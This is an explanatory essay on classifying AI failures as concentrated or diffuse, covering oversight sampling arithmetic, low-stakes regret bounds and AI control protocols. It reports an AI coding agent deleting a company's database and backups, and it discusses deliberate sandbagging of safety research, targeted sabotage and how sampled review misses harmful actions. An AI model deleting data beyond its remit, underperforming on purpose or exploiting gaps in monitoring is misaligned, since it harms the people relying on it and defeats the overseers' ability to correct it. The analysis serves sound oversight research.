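# Criteria for classifying AI failures as concentrated or diffuse

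## What counts as a concentrated or a diffuse failure

AI safety researchers classify AI failures by how the harm is spread across a system's actions. A failure is concentrated if the system can do grave harm in a few actions or in a short time, and diffuse if grave harm builds up only from many actions over a long time. An action here means a single output that has an effect, such as a command, a code change or a document. The distinction matters mainly to people who supervise AI systems in use, because it affects which actions they must check beforehand and which they can review later.

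Two hypothetical cases illustrate the extremes. In the concentrated case, a company lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself) manage its servers, and the agent deletes the company's only backups with one command. In the diffuse case, an AI developer has an agent help with thousands of pieces of safety research, and the agent does each of them slightly worse than it could, leaving a bug in one and running a needlessly slow experiment in another. No single piece would alarm anyone, but after a year the research is far behind where it should be.

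A real incident similar to the invented case of the deleted backups happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and all volume-level backups in a single call to the company's cloud provider. "It took 9 seconds," he added in the post, which Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reproduces. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Most of what is known comes from Crane. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that the incident ended well thanks to the cloud provider, whereas the company in the invented case has nothing to fall back on.

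Deliberate degradation of research by an AI is still hypothetical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists it first among eight pathways to catastrophe, calling it diffuse sandbagging (sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability). Because people were still frequently involved in every critical part of its research, Anthropic judged that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. This is a developer's estimate about its own model, and a fourfold delay would still be substantial. Anthropic also expected human involvement to offer less protection as it handed more of the work to AI. By the time of its April 2026 report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it was using that model heavily for coding and data generation.

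In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested for such behaviour by putting models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and asking them to help with research tasks, some of them relevant to safety. It found no confirmed sabotage. The institute had given an AI grader notes on good and poor performance in each scenario, but it had no confirmed cases to tune the grader on, so the researchers relied on reading transcripts by hand. A person reading one transcript can spot a blatant act but will probably struggle to spot a small loss of quality, so the result is more reassuring about blatant sabotage than about subtle sabotage.

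### How people oversee an AI at work

An AI's overseer is the people and systems that review its actions and can correct or stop it. Oversight runs in a loop. The AI acts, and the overseer examines some of its actions. If the overseer finds something wrong, people repair the damage, restrict the AI, or train it further on the examples found. Then the AI, somewhat changed, goes back to work.

The share is small because careful review takes a lot of time. Engineers who carefully read every line of AI-written code would often do better to write the code themselves. Developers also can't do all their checking before release, since good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in use, so review continues while the AI is at work, usually in layers. A lightweight automatic monitor can check everything and flag anything odd for a person to look at for a few minutes. Whatever that person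 cannot settle goes to a slower investigation, which may take days or months. Anthropic described several such layers for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff see much of the model's work as they use it, automatic monitors check its coding sessions afterwards, and another monitor examines the code changes it submits.

Suppose, for illustration, that the overseer reviews a random 5% of actions and takes two days over each. The command that deletes the backups has a 5% chance of being reviewed, and even then the review ends two days after the data is gone. Of 4,000 slightly degraded pieces of research, about 200 are reviewed, and the two-day delay hardly matters because the harm takes a year to build up. However, the reviewer may see nothing wrong in any of the 200.

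In *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes how this distinction affects oversight. AI control is the attempt to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they work against their safeguards. Where a few actions can do something very bad, Greenblatt argues, the overseer should sometimes block suspicious-looking actions until someone has reviewed them. Blocking delays the work, so the review has to be fast, and the overseer has to be good at picking out the few actions that need it. Where nothing very bad can happen quickly, the AI can keep working and its actions can be reviewed later, even much later.

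Greenblatt expects harm from only a few actions mostly where an AI breaks one of the developer's internal security rules, such as the rule that a monitor watches every agent. Sabotaged research and harmful side effects mostly require bad behaviour in many actions. He allows exceptions. Some outputs are so important that a few bad actions would do serious damage, though he thinks these outputs are rare and easy to identify. Some uses, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots, also leave no time for review.

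Diffuse failures can be harder to oversee than concentrated ones. In its report, Anthropic counts monitoring as a moderate source of assurance against targeted sabotage, in which a model would spoil research through a small set of well-chosen actions. It counts monitoring as only a weak source of assurance against diffuse sandbagging, and relies instead on its finding that the model is unlikely to have goals that would produce such behaviour. The reasoning is that a targeted act would look fairly clearly wrong to anyone who saw it, and that catching even a low percentage of such acts would prompt a search for the rest. Although sampling can easily miss a few targeted acts and would regularly pick up diffuse sandbagging, a slightly poor experiment looks like ordinary mediocre work and so wouldn't prompt a search.

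### Four questions to ask of a failure

The definition at the head of this section combines several properties, and at least four could explain why deleting the backups is a concentrated failure: the stakes of each action, the number of actions, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how long the overseer takes to notice.

| Question | Deleted backups | Degraded research |
|---|---|---|
| How much can a single action cost? | Nearly the whole loss | Almost nothing |
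| How many harmful actions does grave harm need? | One | Thousands |
| Can anyone undo the harm at an acceptable cost? | No, there is no other copy | Largely, by redoing the poor work as it comes to light |
| Is the harm complete before the overseer can recognise it? | Yes, within seconds | No, there are months in which to notice |

On every row, the backups count as concentrated and the research as diffuse. Cases like these can be classified without deciding which property the distinction rests on, which may be why writers have used the terms for years without settling that question. The last row needs care because the company learns of its lost backups within minutes, while the developer may not learn of its degraded research for a year. The relevant measure is the delay relative to the time the harm takes to become grave, not the delay alone.

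Suppose an agent writes a program for a company to run once a year, on 31 December, to archive its customer records. Because one line is wrong, the program will erase the records when it runs, and there is no other copy.

A single action causes the entire loss in this failure, so by stakes and by number of actions it is as concentrated as the deleted backups. But if the agent wrote the line in January, anyone who notices it before the end of December can correct it in a minute. For most of the year, then, the harm is easy to avoid and the overseer has plenty of time, much as with the degraded research, but neither is true by the last day. Both judgments also depend on whether the harmful action is writing the line, months before the loss, or running it, only seconds before.

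The overseer doesn't need to make the agent wait in January, because any review before the program runs is soon enough. The review does have to find the one faulty line, and a random 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time, with no later faulty lines to give the reviewer another chance. Greenblatt recommends both searching for the particular action and holding up the agent until it is reviewed when failures are concentrated, but only the search is needed here.

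A reader made nearly this objection in a comment on the essay, giving the example of catastrophically insecure code that rarely runs. The reader also mentioned a batch of training data that would spoil the next model, but that a developer could catch at any point before training on it. The comment seems right on this point. An action can be catastrophic by itself even if nobody has to stop it in the moment, and a definition that treats "few actions" as if it meant "short time" obscures this difference.

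### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is recent and has changed with its users' purposes. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called a low-stakes situation, in which no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over long periods counts. He defined it mathematically in terms of the most that any single action can change. He wanted an easier version of the alignment problem to work on first, and was not classifying failures. In 2023 Greenblatt and his colleague Fabien Roger introduced the term "concentrated failures" for catastrophes that happen in so few actions, or so fast, that reviewers have no chance to catch them. They contrasted these with "auditing failures", in which a reviewer looks at the bad action and fails to recognise it. They chose this contrast because they were asking which technique would have had to be better.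 By 2025 Greenblatt was contrasting concentrated with "non-concentrated" failures, and he added in Redwood Research's essay that there would be "a spectrum of how concentrated the problematic behavior is". The word "diffuse" appears in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, which sets "Diffuse Sandbagging" beside "Targeted Sabotage". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, keeps the pairing, with "Broad/diffuse sandbagging" and "Targeted undermining" as the first two of its eight pathways.

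### Intent and total harm are separate matters

A concentrated failure need not be an attack, though it is easy to mistake it for one because so much of this writing comes from people worried about hostile AI. Greenblatt's usage encourages that reading. In his essay, an AI behaves badly only if it acts differently from how it would have acted without being actively misaligned, that is, without working towards goals its developers did not intend. This definition excludes honest mistakes.

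Accidental failures should fall within the distinction too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, says the agent deleted the data "mistakenly" after misinterpreting a routine task. The summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. If it is correct, PocketOS suffered an accidental concentrated failure, whereas the targeted sabotage in Anthropic's report would be a deliberate one. Diffuse failures can also be accidental or deliberate, since a developer could get the same year of poor results from a model that is mediocre at research as from one that sandbags. Intent does affect how likely a grave failure is, because a hostile agent would presumably choose its moment, while a careless one errs at arbitrary points. But intent doesn't change how many actions the harm took or whether a copy of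 the data survives.

The other confusion is between concentrated failures and large ones. It arises partly from the older terms, "low stakes" and "high stakes", because a low-stakes failure sounds like a minor one. An agent that loses a company $10 million in one action does the same total damage as an agent that loses it $1,000 in each of 10,000 actions. Christiano explicitly said that the total could be enormous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and argued that things could still go badly wrong, one piece at a time, if people could not understand what their AI systems were doing.

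Risk researchers often classify failures by cause and by size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, separates misuse by people, misaligned systems and systemic effects on society, then ranks severity from harm to individuals up to threats to human civilisation. Neither classification depends on how many actions a failure took. The loss at PocketOS took one call and was severe for a small company and its customers, but it sits near the bottom of any scale that ends with threats to civilisation. The survey's systemic risks include the slow erosion of people's ability to tell truth from fiction, which could do far wider damage without any single AI system behaving badly.

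## Stakes per action

Christiano's definition of a low-stakes situation quantifies how much damage a single action can do. He considered an AI that receives a sequence of inputs and produces one output for each. For example, an agent might manage the servers of a company that has $10 million to lose, and issue a million commands in all.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | The number of steps, with one input and one output at each | A million commands |
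| Uₜ(y) | The expected utility (the value of the outcome) if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step | What the company can expect to have left if the agent issues command y and behaves well from then on |
| ρ | The largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs | $10, the most that one command can cost |
| k | The retraining delay: how many steps pass before the developer has trained the AI on a given output | 100 commands |

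"Aligned" here means acting as the AI's developers intend. Christiano's goal was for an AI's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T, written O(ρk√T). Learning theorists call this shortfall "regret".

The condition that the AI is aligned at every later step separates the harm caused by one output from the harm caused by whatever the AI does next. In the earlier example, an archiving program with one faulty line is due to run on 31 December. If an aligned agent would reread the program in the spring and correct the line, the expected harm from writing it is almost zero. If nobody would open the file again, the company will lose all its records. The stakes of writing the line therefore depend on how likely someone is to fix it in time.

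The limit ρ also has to hold at every step, including in situations the AI itself has created. If an agent starts with harmless permissions but could acquire dangerous ones, ρ is large from the start.

### Why training on past actions can be enough

A deployed AI encounters situations unlike those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Christiano argued that developers can largely ignore this problem when stakes are low. The AI does poorly in a new situation at first, then adapts as the developer trains it on what it did there. Its mistakes in the meantime are acceptable because each does at most ρ harm.

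His formal argument, which he gave for k = 1, splits the total loss into the losses at single steps. Suppose an aligned agent would earn a company $100 over three steps. The actual agent makes a poor choice at the first step, which lowers the expected total to $98 even if it is aligned from then on. At the second step it acts as an aligned agent would, so the expected total stays at $98. At the third it makes a $5 mistake, and the company ends with $93. The regret is $7, the sum of the $2, $0 and $5 lost at the three steps.

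The same addition works for any number of steps. If yₜ is the AI's actual output and aₜ is the aligned model's, then Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ), because both sides refer to the same history, with actual outputs up to step t and aligned ones afterwards. When we sum Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all steps, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total equals the regret.

Each term in that sum is the loss on one decision, which training can reduce. A developer who knew Uₜ could use it as the training signal and adjust the model slightly after every action, making high-loss outputs less likely. For some kinds of problem, results from online learning (the study of systems that learn while in use) show that total regret under this procedure grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per action shrinks as 1/√T. The factor ρ sets the scale of each loss, and k enters because the AI can keep repeating a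 mistake until training corrects it.

We can judge this guarantee by comparing it with the worst possible loss, ρT, which occurs if every action goes as badly as it can. Leaving out constants, the bound divided by this loss is ρk√T / ρT, or k/√T. With k = 100, the ratio is 1 at 10,000 actions, so up to that point the bound is no better than assuming the worst. The ratio falls to 0.1 at a million actions and to 0.01 at a hundred million. For the server agent, which runs a million commands with $10 at stake in each, the bound limits the company's loss to $1 million, compared with a worst possible loss of $10 million. The missing constants could change these figures considerably, but the ratio would still fall in proportion to 1/√T.

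### When one action can destroy everything

Now suppose the same agent can delete the company's only backups, which would ruin the company. The stakes per action rise from $10 to $10 million, so the bound rises to $10 million × 100 × 1,000, or $1 trillion. The company has only $10 million to lose, so the agent could ruin it with its first command and stay far within the bound. The ratio k/√T is still a reassuring 0.1, but it is now a tenth of $10 trillion, which is far more than the company could ever lose.

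If one action can destroy everything of value, then ρ equals the total value at stake. Since k and √T are both at least 1, the bound is never smaller than that total, so retraining faster or running the AI for longer cannot make the guarantee useful. Training cannot help after the disaster either, because there are no later actions to improve. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes learning purely by trial and error as "hopeless" when any untried action could be a disaster.

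Christiano therefore said the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage that AI can do before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. This condition combines two of the four properties. Ten-dollar commands would also ruin the company if the agent could issue a million of them before anyone retrained it. An AI that acts much faster than its developer can respond can thus create a high-stakes situation in Christiano's sense even if no single action matters much.

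### What the proof assumes

Christiano acknowledged gaps in the argument. The √T result holds for convex losses, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley, so training that keeps going downhill ends up near the lowest point. Neural network losses are not convex, and for them he could offer only informal reasons to expect a similar result. He argued that if training fails to find the best model, this should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. Any satisfactory alignment method would in any case have to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He also said that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this picture, and that he would change his mind if others were not.

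A reader of the essay questioned the comparison with the best model that training could find, because without the AI, people might do the work, and might do it better than that model. This objection seems fair from the point of view of a company choosing between an agent and its own engineers, since an agent with small regret relative to a mediocre model could still do worse than the engineers.

The utilities are a bigger difficulty because nobody can compute Uₜ(y) for a real decision. The best choice may depend on facts that come to light only years later. Christiano accepted a weaker goal, that the AI should do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given the available information, but not necessarily in every outcome.

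Even this weaker goal requires a training signal that tracks what people care about. If reviewers cannot tell a slightly degraded experiment from a sound one, training on a million such experiments will not improve the next one. This is the deterioration "in a thousand tiny pieces" that Christiano warned of. Another reader observed that under the low-stakes assumption, the AI does not have to be prepared for unfamiliar situations in advance, but the training signal has to be right in all of them. A small ρ is good evidence against a concentrated failure but protects much less against a diffuse one.

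### Failures that fit the definition badly

Greenblatt and Roger gave reasons for drawing their own distinction instead of adopting Christiano's. One concerns an AI that hacks its developer's servers in a few actions, in a way that even the best reviewers would not recognise. The stakes are high, but if the AI had needed to do this many times and the reviewers would have missed it every time, lowering the stakes would not have solved the problem. Greenblatt and Roger were therefore unsure whether to call the failure high-stakes or low-stakes.

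The difficulty comes from using "concentrated" and "diffuse" to say what would have prevented a failure. If the terms describe only how the harm is spread over actions, the hack is a concentrated failure that reviewers would also not have recognised. The developer would have to address both the reviewing and the speed of the harm.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the mathematics concerns what happens as T grows without limit, while real developers have limited time. Some mistakes show up only in results a year later, and some reviews take a large team many weeks, so a developer gets few chances to learn from either. If people can correct an AI only once a year, each year counts as one step, and k is 1, then the bound is still about 0.32 of the worst possible loss after ten years and takes a hundred years to reach 0.1. Greenblatt and Roger added that some bad actions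 have only a tiny chance of being noticed in review, in which case the exact number of reviewed actions makes a large difference that a formula about the long run doesn't show.

### A safety case built on low stakes

The fullest use of the definition so far is in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges the argument. Training rewards the winner, and is meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

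Much of the design is meant to keep the stakes low. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does one to two weeks' worth of human research in that time. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the datacentre. Another copy of the model advises the researchers but cannot run any code. Debate continues on every action while the agent works, and the developer retrains the model every k steps. The developer uses the finished paper only if it passes all of a further series of debates.

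In this argument, debate training and continued retraining keep the share of bad actions below some small rate, ε. Successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and an agent with that error rate is very unlikely to reach Z in a single run. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes about ten bad ones, which is too few if sabotage takes fifty. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, which is a sensible precaution against a hostile model.

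In a footnote, they extend Christiano's bound to O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains even when debate training works as intended. Dividing by the worst possible loss gives k/√T + ε′, again leaving out constants. The table uses assumed values of 100 for k and 1% for ε′.

| Actions (T) | k/√T | k/√T + ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.02 |
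| 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.011 |

Continued retraining shrinks k/√T but does not change ε′, so the total never falls below 1% of the worst possible loss. The loss in dollars therefore keeps growing with the number of actions. With $10 at stake per action, the remaining mistakes could cost $10 million over a hundred million actions. Small stakes limit the damage from any one mistake, but a diffuse failure can still build up from mistakes that training never removes.

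The sketch deals with such accumulation mainly by resetting the datacentre, which makes it harder for the agent to coordinate its errors across runs. Resetting would help against a plan that needs several runs, but much less against a model that makes every piece of research slightly worse, because such a model needs no plan and no memory of earlier runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that catching errors that are harmless individually but harmful in total might need other methods.

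They also write that the assumption "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems". Without it, two of their four main claims fail. The developer can no longer rely on retraining to keep the error rate down, and a few errors may be enough to cause a disaster. One of their ideas for such settings is to train on candidate actions before the AI carries any of them out. They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques, but think it could be useful if an early, carefully confined system could do the safety research needed for later, more dangerous ones.

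### Later work on the assumption

The sketch relied on a debate protocol that was not yet public. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) supplied it and identified stability as a critical requirement, meaning that small changes in the probabilities used in an argument must not change its outcome. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol whose answers are correct in the worst case, not just on average. High-stakes settings need this kind of guarantee because a single wrong answer can cause a disaster. The result covers only the rules of debate, so a developer would still have to show that training produces a model that follows the winning strategy.

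Mistakes by the judge could undermine that training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats debate as an online learning problem and shows that a few errors in judgement can lead to a large error in what the model learns. So ε′ may not be small even if human judges are seldom wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the safety case sketch, challenges the low-stakes assumption most directly. The team considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and the results feed into an overall assessment of whether the next model is safe. They worry relatively little about distribution shift, for which they name online learning as a promising remedy. They worry more about tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far a laboratory result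 applies to a real model. On these tasks, training on human approval would leave the kind of errors that reviewers miss.

These errors matter because people act on the overall assessment. If it is too optimistic, the developer may release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. In Christiano's terms, the decision to release has a very large ρ, even if ρ is tiny for each of the experiments behind it.

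Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support the claim that the next model is safe but share a hidden assumption. Suppose each paper has a one in five chance of being wrong. All ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases if their errors were independent, but in one case in five if they all depended entirely on the shared assumption. A confined research agent can therefore be a low-stakes system only until somebody bases a high-stakes decision on its work.

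One reviewer of Christiano's essay concluded in retrospect that existing techniques were good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress on training AI for hard-to-judge tasks, which makes that conclusion look premature for safety research, though it may be fair for work whose quality people can easily check. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the institute tested research assistants for sabotage. Those tests cannot settle the matter because they bear on how often a model misbehaves, not on how much harm a single act could do.

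### Stakes in real systems

As Christiano pointed out, the low-stakes assumption has a practical advantage because it concerns the problem the AI faces, not the AI itself. A company can reduce ρ without knowing anything about its agent's motives, for example by keeping a backup the agent cannot reach. The consequences then follow mathematically if ρk is small and the training signal is sound.

It cannot show that ρk is small for a given system. The stakes per action are a maximum over every output the AI could produce, including outputs nobody has thought of. People have to estimate that maximum by imagining attacks and accidents. Buhl and colleagues likewise rely on expert threat modelling to establish how many bad actions sabotage would take. A company that listed what its agent could do might easily leave out a call like the one that wiped PocketOS's database and backups.

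The result also depends on what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list among their open questions. Suppose the server agent works in tasks of 100 commands each, and the developer retrains it between tasks. If each command is one action, the stakes are $10, the delay is 100 and there are a million steps, so the bound is $1 million. If each task is one action, the stakes are $1,000, the delay is 1 and there are 10,000 steps, so the bound is $100,000. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but counting in tasks makes the stakes per action a hundred times higher and the bound ten times lower.

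Grouping commands into tasks raises the stakes of each action and shortens the delay by the same factor, so the product ρk is $1,000 under both counts. The damage an AI can do before its developer retrains it is therefore a more reliable basis for classifying failures than the damage it can do in one action.

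## The number of harmful actions

Christiano's definition is based on the stakes of each action, whereas Greenblatt and Roger's 2023 definition is based on whether a catastrophe takes too few actions, or too little time, for review to catch it. Under their definition, review can fail because the overseer never looks at a harmful action or because the overseer finishes reviewing it too late. The number of harmful actions mainly affects whether the overseer looks at one.

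Greenblatt and Roger considered an overseer who carefully reviews a small random share of an AI's actions, such as 2%. They calculated that if a catastrophe takes 20 harmful actions, this overseer has only a 33% chance of reviewing at least one of them.

### How few is few

Let r be the review rate, the share of actions that the overseer examines. A single harmful action goes unreviewed with probability 1 − r, or 0.98 if the rate is 2%. Two go unreviewed with probability 0.98 × 0.98, and n of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that the overseer reviews at least one is therefore

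1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each action has a 2% chance of being reviewed, the chance that all 20 harmful actions escape review is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. This leaves the 33% chance in the example that at least one is reviewed. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 harmful actions, the point at which 0.98ⁿ falls to 0.05. For a small review rate r, the number needed for a 95% chance is about 3/r, which gives 150 here.

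| Review rate | Chance of reviewing at least one of 20 harmful actions | Harmful actions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

Whether a number of harmful actions counts as few depends on what share of actions the overseer reviews. If a failure involves twenty harmful actions, an overseer who reviews one action in a thousand will probably miss them all, while one who reviews one in five will probably review at least one. The same failure can therefore be concentrated at one company and diffuse at another. A failure that takes only one action, like the deletion at PocketOS, is an exception because one action counts as few unless the overseer reviews everything.

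The chance that people review at least one harmful action depends on the review rate for harmful actions, which can be much higher than the overall rate. If an automatic monitor picks out suspicious actions well enough that each harmful one has a 20% chance of review, 14 harmful actions are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is reviewed, even if people read only 2% of everything the AI does.

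The formula also explains how Greenblatt and Roger related their terms to Christiano's. They wrote that under random review, a low-stakes failure is always an auditing failure, meaning that reviewers didn't recognize the harmful actions they sampled. In the earlier example of 4,000 slightly degraded pieces of research, the chance that a 5% sample includes none of them is roughly one in 10⁸⁹, so if the research still falls a year behind, the cause is a failure of recognition. A high-stakes failure can happen either because the sample missed the harmful action or because reviewers didn't recognize it.

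### When reviewers miss what they see

Reviewers also miss some of the harmful actions they examine. If they recognise only a quarter of them, the chance that they both review and recognise a given harmful action falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the number of harmful actions needed for a 95% chance of recognising at least one rises from 149 to 598. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists the equivalent rate for inspecting shipments for pests, "efficacy of detection", separately from the confidence level and the sample size.

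The classification is more useful if it depends on how many harmful actions the overseer gets to see, and treats whether reviewers recognise them as harmful as a separate matter. Suppose reviewers recognise only one in a thousand of the degraded pieces of research they review. With a 5% review rate, they would have an 18% chance of recognising any of the 4,000, and it would take about 60,000 to bring that chance to 95%. If "few" meant that the overseer probably won't catch the failure, 4,000 would count as few, and a year of slow sabotage would be classified as a concentrated failure only because reviewers rarely recognised the sabotage.

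### Lessons from quality control

Manufacturers have long used this arithmetic. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, credits Harold Dodge and Harry Romig with popularising acceptance sampling. The US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every one would leave none to ship, but testing none would risk disaster in the field. Inspectors therefore test a random sample from each batch and accept or reject the whole batch on the result. The method also suits cases where full inspection would be too slow or too expensive, as it is for anyone overseeing an AI that works faster than people can read.

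NIST also quotes Dodge's 1942 view that inspectors should check important characteristics more heavily, and check less as a producer's record improves. The first part of this advice applies well to AI, but the second is riskier because a system could deliberately build up a good record before doing anything harmful.

In 1974 Gerald Hahn, a statistician at General Electric, described the smallest samples that would reliably reject a bad lot if inspectors accept a lot only when every sampled unit is sound. For a 95% chance of rejecting a large lot with 2% defective units, the same formula again gives a sample of 149. Hahn considered it a serious shortcoming that a lot must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of acceptance. A lot with 0.2% defective units, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about 26% of the time.

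An overseer who shut down an AI at the first bad action would have the same problem, since honest agents make mistakes too. Most overseers will want more evidence before they act, which raises the number of harmful actions an AI can take first. At a 2% review rate, an overseer who waits until reviewers have found three harmful actions has a 95% chance of responding only after the AI has taken 313, compared with 149 for an overseer who responds to the first one found.

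A clean sample also cannot rule out harmful actions. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, warns in its guidance that sampling can never prove a pest absent, only that its frequency is below a stated level with a known confidence. Suppose reviewers read 20,000 of a server agent's million commands, or 2%, and find nothing wrong. If they recognise every harmful command they read, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 149 of the million were harmful. A share that small would reassure a bullet manufacturer, but not a company that 20 harmful commands could ruin. Similarly, in data poisoning (placing harmful examples in a model's training data), a fixed number of documents becomes a smaller share of the training set as the set grows.

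### Starting from the harm

Nuclear inspectors have a problem closer to that of an AI's overseer, because they look for deliberate concealment and the harm has a threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material from civilian use. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the agency measures the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

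The number of items an operator must empty to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material depends on how much each item holds. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few items as possible. In an invented example, a bomb needs 8 kg and a store has 200 containers. If each container holds 2 kg, the operator has to empty only four, and inspectors must check 105 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the emptied containers. If each holds 0.1 kg, the operator has to empty 80, and inspectors need to check only six.

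An overseer of AI could reason the same way. If each of the server agent's commands costs at most $10, the agent would need at least a million harmful commands to lose the company its $10 million. The minimum number of actions is the threshold of grave harm divided by ρ, Christiano's stakes per action. So as long as harms simply add up, the number of actions is not an independent criterion.

Nuclear inspectors can calculate how many items an operator needs because they can weigh a container. The calculation is harder if the contents vary, since that number is then uncertain. An AI's actions vary far more. The same agent may correct a spelling mistake and change the access rules for a database within a minute, so the average harm per action would be almost useless for estimating how few actions could do grave harm.

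### What counts as one action

An agent's work has no natural unit for counting actions. An agent might issue a hundred commands to produce one code change, and make several code changes to complete one task. In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt writes of harm in "a small number of actions (potentially even in a single trajectory)". A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps an agent takes on a task, and a long one can contain hundreds of commands, so "a small number of actions" could mean one command or several hundred.

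Philosophers disagree about how to count actions even when a person makes only one movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives Donald Davidson's example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson, these are three descriptions of one action. Alvin Goldman held that they are different actions because they involve different properties. This has the odd result that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling is doing three different pumpings. Davidson's view also has a difficulty. We naturally say that someone who poisons a household by pumping contaminated water caused the poisoning by moving his hands. If the poisoning and the hand movement are the same action, then he also caused the hand movement by moving his hands.

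Davidson's way of counting suits an overseer better, because when an agent sends a command that deletes a database and ruins a company, the reviewer has one thing to check, not three. But the dispute is about different descriptions of the same event, so resolving it doesn't determine whether a hundred commands in a row are a hundred actions or one long one.

The best reply is to count the overseer's chances to review instead of looking for a natural unit. ASTM, a standards organisation, defines an item in sampling as an object or quantity of material on which someone can make a set of observations. It counts an item as non-conforming if it has at least one defect. For AI, this means that if reviewers read whole code changes, a change with ten harmful lines is one harmful action, but if they read command by command, each command is an action.

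This reply also settles the case of a thousand copies of a model that each act once. The overseer has a thousand chances to review the model's bad decision, even though we might call it a single decision because the copies are identical. At a 2% review rate, reviewers would see about 20 of these actions, and the chance that they would see none is about one in 600 million. The failure is therefore diffuse by number of actions, although it would still be too fast for review if all the copies acted within a minute.

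### Actions that are harmful only together

A reader of the 2023 essay raised a case that is harder to count. Two pieces of code might each be sound but rest on conflicting assumptions, and together make a program insecure. A reviewer would have to see both to notice the problem. At a 2% review rate, the chance of reviewing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. Even then, two different people might review them weeks apart and miss the conflict.

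A natural solution is to review larger units, such as whole tasks, so that one person sees both pieces, but this has a drawback. The server agent's tasks have 100 commands each. Reviewers could read a random 2% of all commands or a random 2% of whole tasks, which is the same amount of reading. The table shows the chance that they see enough to recognise the harm, assuming that they always recognise it when they have seen enough.

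| Harmful commands | Reviewing 2% of commands | Reviewing 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20, each recognisable alone, in 20 different tasks | 33% | 33% |
| 20, each recognisable alone, all in one task | 33% | 2% |
| 2, recognisable only together, in the same task | 0.04% | 2% |
| 2, recognisable only together, in different tasks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Reading whole tasks instead of individual actions makes a reviewer fifty times more likely to see both halves of a conflict within a task, but much less likely to see a burst of plainly harmful commands. When the two halves are in different tasks, neither method helps, and an overseer would have to test the finished program as a whole.

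The benefit of larger units also depends on reviewers reading them properly. Sharma, Barke and Zorn warn in *Willful Disobedience* that judging an agent only by its outcome can miss serious faults along the way, such as unsafe tool use or a broken instruction. Their program, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the full record of its work against them. A reviewer who looked only at whether a task succeeded would nominally have one chance to review it, but would have little chance of catching such faults.

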